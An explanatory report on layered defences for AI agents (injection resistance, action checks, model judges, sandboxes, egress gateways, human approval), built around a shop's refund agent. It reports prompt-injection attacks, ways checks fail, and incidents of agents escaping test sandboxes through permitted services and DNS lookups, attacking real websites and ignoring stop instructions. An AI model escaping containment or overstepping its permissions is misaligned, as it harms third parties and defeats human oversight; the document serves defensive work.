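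There is good evidence that training helps. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. This suggests that resistance depends on how developers train a model, not simply on how capable it is. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's built-in attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. But CAISI's increase from 11% to 81% shows that a model that resists a fixed attack can still be vulnerable to others.

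Supporters of partial defences hope that one layer will catch what another misses. Suppose the model follows 0.5% of injections and a filter misses 10%. If these failures are independent, only 0.05% of injections get past both. If the filter misses every injection that fools the model, the rate stays at 0.5%. An attacker who can keep trying will look for wording that defeats both, so a designer shouldn't multiply the two rates without testing the layers together.

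Structural guarantees hold only if the labels and policies are right and the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that information-flow control doesn't prevent a model from inventing facts or misunderstanding its user. A company that adopts CaMeL or FIDES therefore still needs a good model and some of the same additional defenses as other companies.

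The two sides differ most over vague requests. A user may ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, which lets anyone who can edit the page choose the agent's actions. Ma and colleagues found that such tasks were the most vulnerable. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the built-in attack succeeded in 87.5% of them, compared with at most 63.9% for more precise requests. A structural defence would block consequential items on the list or ask the user about them, while a well-trained model would judge each item and usually get it right. The user never said which items she wanted, so whether she would have wanted a particular one can't be determined from a label.

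Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are right about guarantees, since no combination of training and filters has yet provided one. It can still make sense to use a general-purpose agent. A coding assistant often has to read unfamiliar instructions and act on them, and strict policies would block much of that work, so its designer may reasonably rely on the model's judgement and limit the damage through permissions and isolation. Attackers can send the refund agent as many messages as they like, and its job is narrow and repetitive, so the shop loses little by setting the sequence of actions in code.

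## Checking each action before it runs

Fixing the sequence of steps in code determines which tools the refund agent uses, but an employee still has to approve each refund. Suppose the shop gets tired of approving $15 refunds and lets the agent pay small ones itself. Software then has to check each payment at an enforcement point. This is a place outside the model that every action of a given type must pass through, and where code can refuse the action.

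### How an enforcement point works

1. **Intercept the call.** The harness holds the tool call instead of running it. Only the enforcement point has the payment credential, so the agent can't reach the payment service another way.
2. **Normalise the arguments.** The code converts "$40", "40.00" and "4e1" to 4,000 cents and rejects anything it can't convert. The payment must use the converted value too, because the payment service might read the original text differently.
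3. **Look up the facts.** The code takes the customer, the order, past refunds and the agent's recent payments from the shop's own records, not from anything the model wrote.
4. **Apply the policy.** The code evaluates the call against the user, the task and the session so far.
5. **Decide and record.** It allows the call, refuses it, asks a person, or returns feedback so that the agent can try something else.

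Normalising a coding agent's actions is harder because the agent can hide a dangerous command inside one that looks harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that treats chained commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates what the script does.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) recommends writing down seven things for each control: who acts, the type of action, the resource it affects, the precondition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. Designers easily forget to name the person responsible. If nobody at the shop is responsible for the 30-day rule, the code may still enforce it after the shop changes the limit to 60 days.

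### Three rules for the refund agent

The shop's policy might look like this in pseudocode. The first rule that refuses, asks or holds ends the check.

```
when the agent requests a refund of AMOUNT:
    ORDER = the order that the harness fixed for this case
    EARLIER = refunds already paid or pending on ORDER

    # Rule 1: time limit
    if ORDER has no delivery date: hold for an employee
    if today is more than 30 days after delivery: refuse

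    # Rule 2: amount
    if AMOUNT is zero or less: refuse
    if EARLIER + AMOUNT is more than ORDER's price: refuse
    if EARLIER + AMOUNT is more than $50: ask an employee

    # Rule 3: running total
    TODAY = all the agent's refunds, paid or pending, in the last 24 hours
    if TODAY + AMOUNT is more than $1,000: hold and alert an employee

    mark AMOUNT as pending, then pay the original card
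```

Rule 2 adds earlier refunds to the new one before comparing the sum with $50. Otherwise the agent could pay $90 as two refunds of $45. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent needs approval for purchases above €5,000. If that limit applies to each order separately, the agent can avoid approval for a €9,000 purchase by splitting it into two orders of €4,500.

Rule 3 catches a problem that no check on a single call or order could. Suppose a message that persuades the agent to accept false damage claims spreads online, and 300 buyers use it overnight to request $40 refunds. Each refund would satisfy the first two rules, and together they would cost the shop $12,000. Rule 3 stops the payments after 25 refunds, or $1,000. It will also hold honest customers' refunds on a busy day, such as after a product recall.

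Running totals are easy to get wrong. Two copies of the agent might both read a total of $960 and each pay $40, so the code must check the total and mark the new amount as pending in a single step. The amount should stay pending until the payment service confirms or rejects it. Then, if the service pays but responds late and the harness resends a full refund request, rule 2 blocks the duplicate.

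### When the check itself fails

If the order database is down, the code can't evaluate any of these rules, so it must not pay. Engineers call this failing closed. According to *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, one developer's reading of the program's code, Claude Code blocks an action whenever its automatic reviewer returns an error, an unreadable answer or nothing. An outage in the check therefore stops the agent's work, but the shop can accept this because a customer can usually wait until morning for $40.

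The agent should be able to tell a check that failed to complete from a refusal, since an incomplete check gives it no reason to change a sound plan. In its coding agent Codex, OpenAI reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials. After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to use a workaround to get the same result.

Feedback on a denied action helps an honest agent recover, but it also gives a manipulated agent another try. Codex therefore interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

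### What rules can enforce

Koch considers a requirement suitable for this kind of rule when software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise, and it would be too late to correct the mistake afterwards. In the purchasing example, a list of approved vendors meets these conditions, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly doesn't.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a realistic policy can be covered by "symbolic guardrails", which are rules that program code can check by logic. The study first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety instructions, and another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven stated requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions. Five of those seven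 applied their rules to every task, and each of the five tested agents with a narrow job.

The researchers then examined three benchmarks in detail. τ²-Bench simulates an airline's customer service, CAR-bench a voice assistant in a car, and MedAgentBench an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they used language models and an automated hazard analysis to write one. They set aside statements that weren't requirements on the agent's behaviour and classified the rest.

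| Benchmark | Requirements that rules could enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| Total | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Simple methods were enough for 88 of the 93. These included checking a tool's arguments, asking the user for confirmation through ordinary code, and replacing the model's text with a fixed template. The other five needed code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information. The medical figure is the least certain to reflect practice, because no hospital wrote the policy it is based on.

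The requirements that rules couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented facts, following a procedure and common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and code can't reliably detect whether the customer has asked. Hong and colleagues suggest that a designer could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but a customer who writes "I want my money back for the hotel" would get nothing.

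Finally, they ran the agents with and without the checks. The agents had the full policy in their prompt both times.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
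| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

Violations had to fall to zero with the checks on, because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. Task success is a more informative measure, and it rose in every comparison, although the gains on τ²-Bench, with only 50 tasks, could be chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped. An agent that would have finished with a wrong action learned why the check had blocked that action and often found a permitted one.

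MedAgentBench also tested the value of narrow tools. When the agent could write its own web requests instead of using eight specific tools, the share of runs that broke a rule rose from 23% to 39%, and from 62% to 78% with manipulative users.

The violation rates may be somewhat overstated. Some checks needed an extra fact, such as the customer's identity, and a run counted as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply it. The models tested are also old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules.

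Agents completed many fewer tasks with the information-flow systems FIDES and CaMeL, but no fewer with these checks. This is probably because a correct solution to an airline task should never break the airline's policy, so an accurate rule stops only runs that were already going wrong. A shop that writes precise rules for its own policy can therefore expect to lose few completed tasks, but those rules won't stop a refund that the policy permits, even if an email misled the agent into issuing it.

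### Rules and model judges

For requirements that rules can't express, a designer can use a model judge, a second language model that decides whether a proposed action is acceptable.

| | Deterministic rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases its author foresaw, using facts that software can observe | Almost any action, including ones nobody foresaw |
| Errors | A wrong or missing rule fails the same way every time | Misses and false alarms that depend on wording and context |
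| Delay | Usually negligible, apart from database lookups | At least one extra call to a model |
| Guarantee | Holds for the rule as written, if every action passes through it | None, only a measured error rate |

Claude Code's auto mode uses both. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit the project it is working on, and a judge reviews all other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flagged. On 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%.

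The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

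Anthropic later gave the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test with 1,053 planted dangerous commands, the judge blocked 89%. The two tests used different cases, so comparing their results doesn't show a trend.

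Judges can do much worse on unfamiliar material. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested them on 1,000 records of agents at work, about half of them unsafe. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the unsafe records, but 68.5% of the records it flagged were unsafe, which implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. On another benchmark, R-Judge, the same model was right 93% of the time. A designer therefore has to test a judge on actions taken by the agent it will review.

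Willison remains unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are non-deterministic, and trusts a sandbox with fixed limits far more. This is a good reason to use rules wherever they can express the requirement. Where they can't, an AI judge is still useful, even if it misses 10% of bad actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines the two in Codex, in line with Willison's preference. A second agent reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

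The shop could likewise have a judge look for suspiciously similar claims. The judge should be able to hold a refund that the rules allow, but never approve one they forbid. Its mistakes can then delay a legitimate refund but not break the three rules.

### Excluding unsafe actions during generation

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, propose preventing the model from writing an unsafe action in the first place. They object that a check on finished actions has to anticipate every possible violation. In their design, a set of tests *c*₁ to *c*ₖ each give an action 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The safe set *C* contains the actions that pass every test. If the model would choose action *a* with probability π(*a*), the safe agent chooses it with probability

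π_safe(*a*) = π(*a*) / (total probability of all actions in *C*)

when *a* is in *C*, and with probability zero otherwise. To implement this, the software that runs the model masks tokens as the model writes. Whenever a next token would lead to an unsafe action, the software sets its probability to zero.

An agent with this distribution provably never chooses an action outside *C*, if the tests are right and the software can recognise from half-written output whether the result will be unsafe. Recognising this is easy when the model picks a reason from four options, but impossible in general for a shell script, because no method can predict what every program will do. The tests also take a single action as their input, so they can't account for the shop's running total unless the designer adds the session's history.

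Masking tokens one at a time doesn't produce the distribution in the formula either. Suppose the model starts to write a refund 90% of the time and passes the case to staff 10% of the time. When it writes a refund, the amount is $500 in 99 cases out of 100 and $40 in the other, and only $40 is allowed. The original probabilities of the two permitted outcomes are 0.9% for the $40 refund and 10% for staff, which the formula rescales to about 8% and 92%. With masking, the model still starts a refund 90% of the time, because a refund can still end in an allowed amount, and then has to write $40. The agent never pays $500, but it pays $40 in 90% of cases instead of about 8%.

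The objection to later checks is fair when they just list prohibitions, but an enforcement point can allow only what is in the safe set the mask uses. It can also record a refused attempt and explain the refusal, which seems to have helped the agents in Hong and colleagues' tests. Masking works well for closed lists and simple formats, but the shop would still need a check before payment.

### The argument for three layers

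In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check, however good, can make an agent safe. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver tells to visit three rooms.

- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions, her authority and the home's rules before the robot observes anything.
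- The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether conditions permit the plan. It blocks one room because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The functional layer monitors movement and force as the robot acts, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each stage depends on information that doesn't exist at the previous one. The paper requires that permission come before action, that judgements about the world be based on observation, and that judgements about movement be based on the movement itself. It then proves that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of these requirements or implicitly contains all three stages.

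The last clause makes the result partly true by definition, since a single component that checks three times counts as three layers. The proof also depends on the type of task. A refund has no trajectory to monitor, and the shop can't decide whether a customer is entitled to a refund until it has looked at the order. The first two layers therefore overlap, and the third has little left to check except that the payment service paid once.

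The paper also derives limits on overall safety. The simplest comes from adding up the layers' failure rates. If three layers each succeed 99% of the time, all three will succeed together at least 97% of the time. But nobody yet knows how to estimate these rates reliably for language model agents, and Bensalem and colleagues call the limits a target for certification. They also leave open how much delay the layers would add and how many useful actions the layers would block.

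The point about timing still applies to the shop. An employee might refund order 4417 by phone after the agent proposes a refund but before it pays. A check at the time of the proposal would miss this, so the shop has to check its rules against current data immediately before payment.

### Google's architecture for Gemini

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, published in November 2026, describes a consumer agent that combines rules, judges and confirmations. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini why her electricity bill was so high last month. Gemini reads her email, opens the utility's website and writes scripts to analyse old statements.

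Classifiers scan each email and page for injections before the planning model reads it. Fixed rules outside the model also limit which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

Two components check Gemini's actions. Policy Guardian checks shell commands, scripts and file edits inside the sandbox. A set of rules quickly handles routine commands, while a model judge compares unclear or risky ones with the user's request and the session's history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user, or give Gemini feedback so that it tries a safer approach.

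Action Safety Agent covers websites and connected apps. It blocks some kinds of task, such as bulk messaging, from the start. Just before an action that would change something, it compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. If the action has real-world impact, it asks the user to confirm, even if they have told Gemini to "always allow" that site. When Gemini reaches a sign-in page, it hands the browser to the user.

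The design uses fixed rules for simple questions, such as whether an address is allowed, and uses judges when the answer depends on what the user wanted. Google gives no error rates for either component, so outsiders can't tell how often a harmful action gets through or how often Gemini interrupts people needlessly. Google also doesn't say whether the session history the judge reads includes text from websites. If it does, an injection could reach both the agent and its judge.

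### Mistakes that defeat the checks

A judge that reads the same manipulated text as the agent can be misled in the same way. Claude Code's judge therefore sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the results of those calls, where injections usually arrive, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the judge to a bad decision. Anthropic found that the judge performed worse when it saw this extra text. Without it, though, the judge can't always tell where a detail came from, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel. Google does something similar in Chrome, where a model that vetoes misaligned actions sees only a description of each action and no unfiltered web content.

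The shop can't copy Claude Code's arrangement directly, because the shop's "user" is a customer who may be lying. Its judge should be given the shop's instructions, the order record, the proposed refund and the reason chosen from the list, but not the email.

Developers also make the mistake of stating a rule only in the prompt. In τ²-Bench, the airline's cancellation tool accepts flights that have already taken off, because only the agent's instructions prohibit cancelling them. A rule that moves into code can also stay in the prompt. If the prompt includes the 30-day limit, the agent can explain it to a customer straight away, rather than only after a tool call is rejected. Removing the rule would shorten the prompt, though, which may help the model follow its other instructions.

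Some systems check only the agent's final answer. *AgentDoG 1.5* proposes using a judge there because a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would slow the agent down. But it acknowledges that this can prevent only harm that the answer itself would cause. When the refund agent writes "Your money is on its way", it has already sent the money. The shop can limit the delay by having a judge check every refund and outgoing email, but not the agent's lookups of its one permitted order.

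Few developers decide to let actions through when a check breaks, but it can happen by accident. If rule 1 didn't handle missing delivery dates, some programming languages would treat the comparison with today's date as false, and the code would pay refunds on parcels that never left the warehouse. A developer may also write code that catches every error from a slow judge and runs the action anyway, so that customers don't wait. An attacker could then get an action through by sending an email long enough to make the judge time out. To find such faults, the shop can switch off each service the check depends on, request a refund and confirm that no money moves.

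## Containing the environment in which the agent runs

The payment check works only if the agent has no other way to reach the payment service. This is true while the refund agent has only its three narrow tools. But suppose the shop also lets it write and run short scripts to read the receipts and photographs customers attach to their emails. A script can try to open any file, start other programs or contact any server without going through the checks on the refund tool. The shop therefore needs a sandbox that limits what a script can reach.

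### What a sandbox has to limit

| Resource | Limit for the shop's scripts | What a script could do without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | This case's attachments, read-only, and a temporary folder | Read other customers' records, or change programs that staff run later |
| Processes | A fixed number, with no administrator rights | Interfere with other programs, or copy itself until the machine stops responding |
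| Credentials | None inside the sandbox | Use the shop's payment key or send it to someone |
| Network | No connections | Send a customer's address to an attacker |
| Computing time and memory | A deadline and a memory cap | Hold up every other case |

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a sample configuration with limits of 100 processes, 2 GB of memory and two processors. The configuration sets no time limit, so an endless loop could keep both processors busy until someone stopped it. The guide also warns that read-only access can expose credentials, because developers often keep passwords and keys in the same folders as their code.

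### Process restrictions, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in what they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. Programs use the kernel by making system calls.

| Type | What it shares with the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files and programs the rules don't block | Very low |
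| Container | The kernel, but with a separate view of files, processes and network | Low |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, which only gVisor's own substitute kernel can call | Almost none for calculation, but opening and closing many files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine, which has its own kernel | One type, Firecracker, can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |

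Process restrictions and containers limit what a program can do through the host's kernel, but the program still calls that kernel directly. The documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". A program in gVisor or a virtual machine has to break through another layer before it can compromise the host. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtual machines are always safer, because the software that imitates their hardware can also have serious flaws.

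Startup delay matters most for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that setting up a container or small virtual machine can be disproportionate for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds, and proposes process restrictions that start in under 10 milliseconds. For most agents, waiting for the model takes much longer than starting a sandbox. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in health care, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The shop's scripts open files from strangers, so a small virtual machine, the kind of sandbox Google uses for Gemini, is worth the slight delay.

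### Why files and network both need limits

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes two boundaries around an agent. The boundary between the sandbox and its host protects the host's files and programs. The boundary between the sandbox and the outside network protects the data inside the sandbox, and protects other people's systems from the agent.

File isolation without network isolation leaves data exposed, because the agent can send out anything it is allowed to read. Even if a script can open only one customer's receipt, a malicious attachment could make it send that customer's name and address to a stranger.

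Network isolation without file isolation can fail too, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out. An agent that can write anywhere might change a file that a program outside the sandbox runs later. For example, the version-control tool git can run small programs called hooks when a developer saves a new version of the code. If the agent adds a hook, that hook may later run with the developer's access to files and the internet. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) shows that the coding tool Cursor blocks its agent from writing to the hooks folder on macOS.

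### Egress through a gateway

An egress allowlist names the destinations an agent may contact and blocks all others. A program inside the sandbox might tamper with the list, so the check belongs outside, in a gateway that all traffic must pass through. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each job in a small virtual machine with no network card.

1. A program in the virtual machine asks a gateway on the host to connect it to a named destination.
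2. The gateway checks the name against the allowlist. If it isn't there, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.
3. The gateway looks up the destination's address itself and refuses addresses on private networks.
4. For an encrypted connection, the gateway checks that the opening message names the same destination as the request.
5. The gateway also acts as a credential proxy, adding any credential the destination needs.

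A separate program records the decisions, and the system stops the virtual machine if it can't save a required record. The gateway handles name lookups because a lookup can carry data out. Ghosh cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026 in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot through lookups, which the network filter didn't cover. Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its developers' end-to-end checks, but the checks covered known weaknesses and didn't include a capable agent searching for new ones.

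Ghosh acknowledges that the gateway doesn't check what the agent sends to a permitted host, and that the host might pass the data on. After a flaw let an attacker receive Claude Cowork's files through Anthropic's own servers, Anthropic began treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that forwards a request to its servers only if the request carries the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

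As with a credential proxy, designers need to restrict what the agent can do at an address as well as which addresses it can reach. For example, the proxy for Claude Code on the web checks that the agent sends code only to the branch the user chose. To make such checks, a gateway usually has to decrypt the traffic, which adds complexity and creates another place where sensitive data is readable. The shop can avoid these problems because its scripts don't need the network.

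Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

### Single-use environments

In a single-use environment, the harness creates a sandbox for one job and deletes it afterwards. Anthropic's claude.ai runs code in containers whose files last only for one session. If the shop creates a new sandbox for each email, a malicious receipt can't leave behind a file that affects the next customer's case.

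Deleting the sandbox also removes useful files and installed software, so the harness has to copy out anything worth keeping. The copies need checking, because a malicious receipt could have influenced them. Tracekit Box returns an agent's changes as a list of edits, with a separate decision for each file and explicit consent required for sensitive ones. Deletion can't reverse anything the agent did outside the sandbox, such as sending an email.

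### Fewer interruptions for coding agents

Cursor introduced sandboxes to reduce consent fatigue among developers who had to approve every command. Agents could run commands freely inside the sandbox and ask for approval only when they needed to go beyond it, usually to use the internet. On macOS, Cursor chose Seatbelt, a set of process restrictions built into the operating system. It rejected virtual machines because they started too slowly and used too much memory, and containers because they would run only Linux programs.

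At first, agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. Cursor changed the error messages to show which limit had blocked the command, and agents recovered much better. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported platforms use the sandbox. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use.

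The two percentages aren't comparable, since one counts stops and the other counts prompts in a different product, and neither measures whether sandboxing prevented harm. Fewer prompts may help users pay attention to those that remain, but users can still approve something dangerous. In Claude Code, a persuasive injection or a tired user can get a command to run outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no component that could grant such an exception, because Anthropic didn't expect its less technical users to be able to judge shell commands.

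Many developers still don't run coding agents in sandboxes. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents did so. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community and university groups, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### When two layers fail together

A designer who doubts that one layer is enough can add another. If each layer misses 5% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both layers will miss only 0.25% of harmful actions (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

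The result changes if both layers depend on a shared component, such as a kernel, whose failure defeats them both. Let *s* be the chance of that failure. If each layer still misses 5% overall and their other misses are independent, the chance that both miss is

*s* + (0.05 − *s*)² / (1 − *s*)

| Chance that the shared component fails | Chance that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.34% |
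| 1% | 1.16% |
| 2% | 2.09% |
| 5% | 5.00% |

A shared component that fails 1% of the time makes the two layers more than four times as likely to miss a harmful action as they would be if they were independent. Adding a third layer that depends on the same component lowers the combined miss rate only from 1.16% to 1.01%. Three independent layers would miss about 0.01% of harmful actions.

Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but its kernel enforces four of them. An agent that took control of that kernel could defeat all four at once, leaving only the two that Anthropic enforces from outside the virtual machine. gVisor's layers are more independent because its kernel shares no code with the host's Linux kernel, and an attacker would have to exploit both to escape.

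Layers with separate code can still share a configuration mistake. If the shop accidentally gives its sandbox access to the folder of customer records, both of gVisor's layers will let a script read those records. To find shared weaknesses, a designer can ask, for each component including the configuration, which layers would stop working if an attacker controlled it.

### Permitted services and test environments

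The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first got out of their test environment through a service they were allowed to use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Every permitted service is therefore part of the boundary. A service often has network access or credentials that the sandbox lacks, so a flaw in the service can undo the sandbox's limits. Suppose the shop's scripts send receipts to an internal service that converts images into text. If that service can reach the internet or the customer database, an attacker who exploits it may be able to reach them too. The shop should give the service as little access as the scripts have, or put the conversion software inside the sandbox. OpenAI has since added network controls meant to ensure that compromising one workload or service isn't enough to reach the internet.

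The protection around a test environment also has to match what runs inside it. Testers often turn off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so the sandbox has to stop actions that those safeguards would normally prevent. Developers may still protect test environments lightly because customers don't use them. OpenAI ran the July evaluation without its production safeguards or its monitoring of the models' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

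OpenAI (2026) also described two cases at outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access but hadn't told them how they could use it, and some took unauthorised actions on real services. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual outgoing data transfers three days after the evaluation began. At the security firm Irregular, testers told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. An agent then attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Testers can catch such a mistake by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before they start the agent.

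### Relying on containment alone

These incidents also support the more pessimistic view that capable agents will find gaps in any containment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July evaluation, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. Torr, an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American, expects such unforeseen events to become more common.

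The evidence supports assuming that any sandbox might fail, but not that all sandboxes are equally weak. A virtual machine with one receipt, no network and a one-minute deadline gives an agent much less to exploit than a research environment with several connected services. The deadline may also help because OpenAI found that some agents took more risks as they spent more effort on a task.

Designers should still combine containment with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* recommends overlapping, independent controls that prevent, detect and limit attacks, and advises companies to keep testing them as systems change. A sandbox makes each escape attempt less likely to succeed, and safer model behaviour makes attempts rarer. In a later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with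 ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't stop the refund agent from misusing its refund tool, because the shop has to let refund requests out, so the shop still needs its payment rules. In case a script escapes, the shop should also run the sandbox on a machine that has no payment credentials or customer database and can't connect to the systems that have them.

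## Placing human approval and making actions reversible

Code can confirm that a $180 refund is within the shop's policy, but not that the customer's blender really arrived broken. An employee can check that, but employees can't check everything, so the shop has to decide which actions justify interrupting someone. For many of the others, it can make sure staff can undo mistakes.

### Sorting actions into four groups

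1. List every action the agent can take, and split any action whose consequences depend on its details. A $15 refund and a $400 refund use the same tool but need separate entries.
2. Assume that the action is a mistake and that the agent repeats it all night. If the agent's job doesn't require the action, or if the result would be too serious to depend on one person's approval, put it under *never allow*.
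3. Work out how staff would reverse the action, who would notice the mistake and how soon. If the harm is trivial, or staff could reverse it completely whenever they noticed, let the action *run freely*.
4. If a delay would give someone time to catch the mistake, let the action *run with delayed effect*. The delay has to be longer than staff usually take to notice.
5. Put the remaining actions under *ask first*. If that produces more requests than staff can review carefully, narrow the tools or lower the limits.

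The shop's hazard table already lists consequences and reversibility, so the sorting is quick.

| Action | If it is a mistake | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order fixed for the case | Nothing changes and nobody outside sees it | Run freely |
| Save a draft reply | Staff can delete it | Run freely |
| Refund up to $50 to the original card | The shop loses a little, or a lot if many customers do the same | Delayed until 10 the next morning |
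| Send a fixed message confirming a refund | The customer expects money she may not get | Delayed until the refund goes out |
| Refund more than $50 | The shop loses more, and the customer may not return it | Ask first |
| Send a reply in the agent's own words | It could promise money or reveal personal data | Ask first |
| Refuse a refund | The customer goes without money the shop owes | Ask first |
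| Pay another account, write to another address or open another order | A stranger gets money or personal data | Never allow |

Staff could easily reverse a wrong refusal, but they would rarely find out about it, so refusals belong under *ask first*. The delay on small refunds adds protection beyond the $1,000 daily limit, because staff can cancel a night's false claims in the morning before any money goes out.

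The harness has to hold an action until a person approves it. Watching the agent isn't enough, because it can act faster than a person can step in. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentions an earlier case in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. Telling the agent to ask first isn't enough either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

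Some coding tools already use similar groups. By default, *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) lets an agent read project files, asks for approval before the agent installs system software and blocks access to stored credentials. It made the intended decision in 13 of 14 tests. In the other, it blocked the deletion of a temporary folder instead of asking for approval, because its rule against deleting the whole disk was too broad. Anthropic designed Claude Code's automatic reviewer never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

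### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the exact action and its effect, but coding agents usually show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. For a refund, the request should show the amount, the card, the order's price and delivery date, any earlier refunds, and whether the shop could get the money back. The approval should cover only those details, so if the agent changes the amount afterwards, the harness has to ask again.

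The reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge to judge the request. An employee who handles returns can tell whether a photograph shows the right kettle, while a colleague in marketing may not know what the shop sells. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended partly on time pressure and on how much they trusted it. They generally understood the work they could see, such as changes and logs, but were less sure how the agent used data out of their view.

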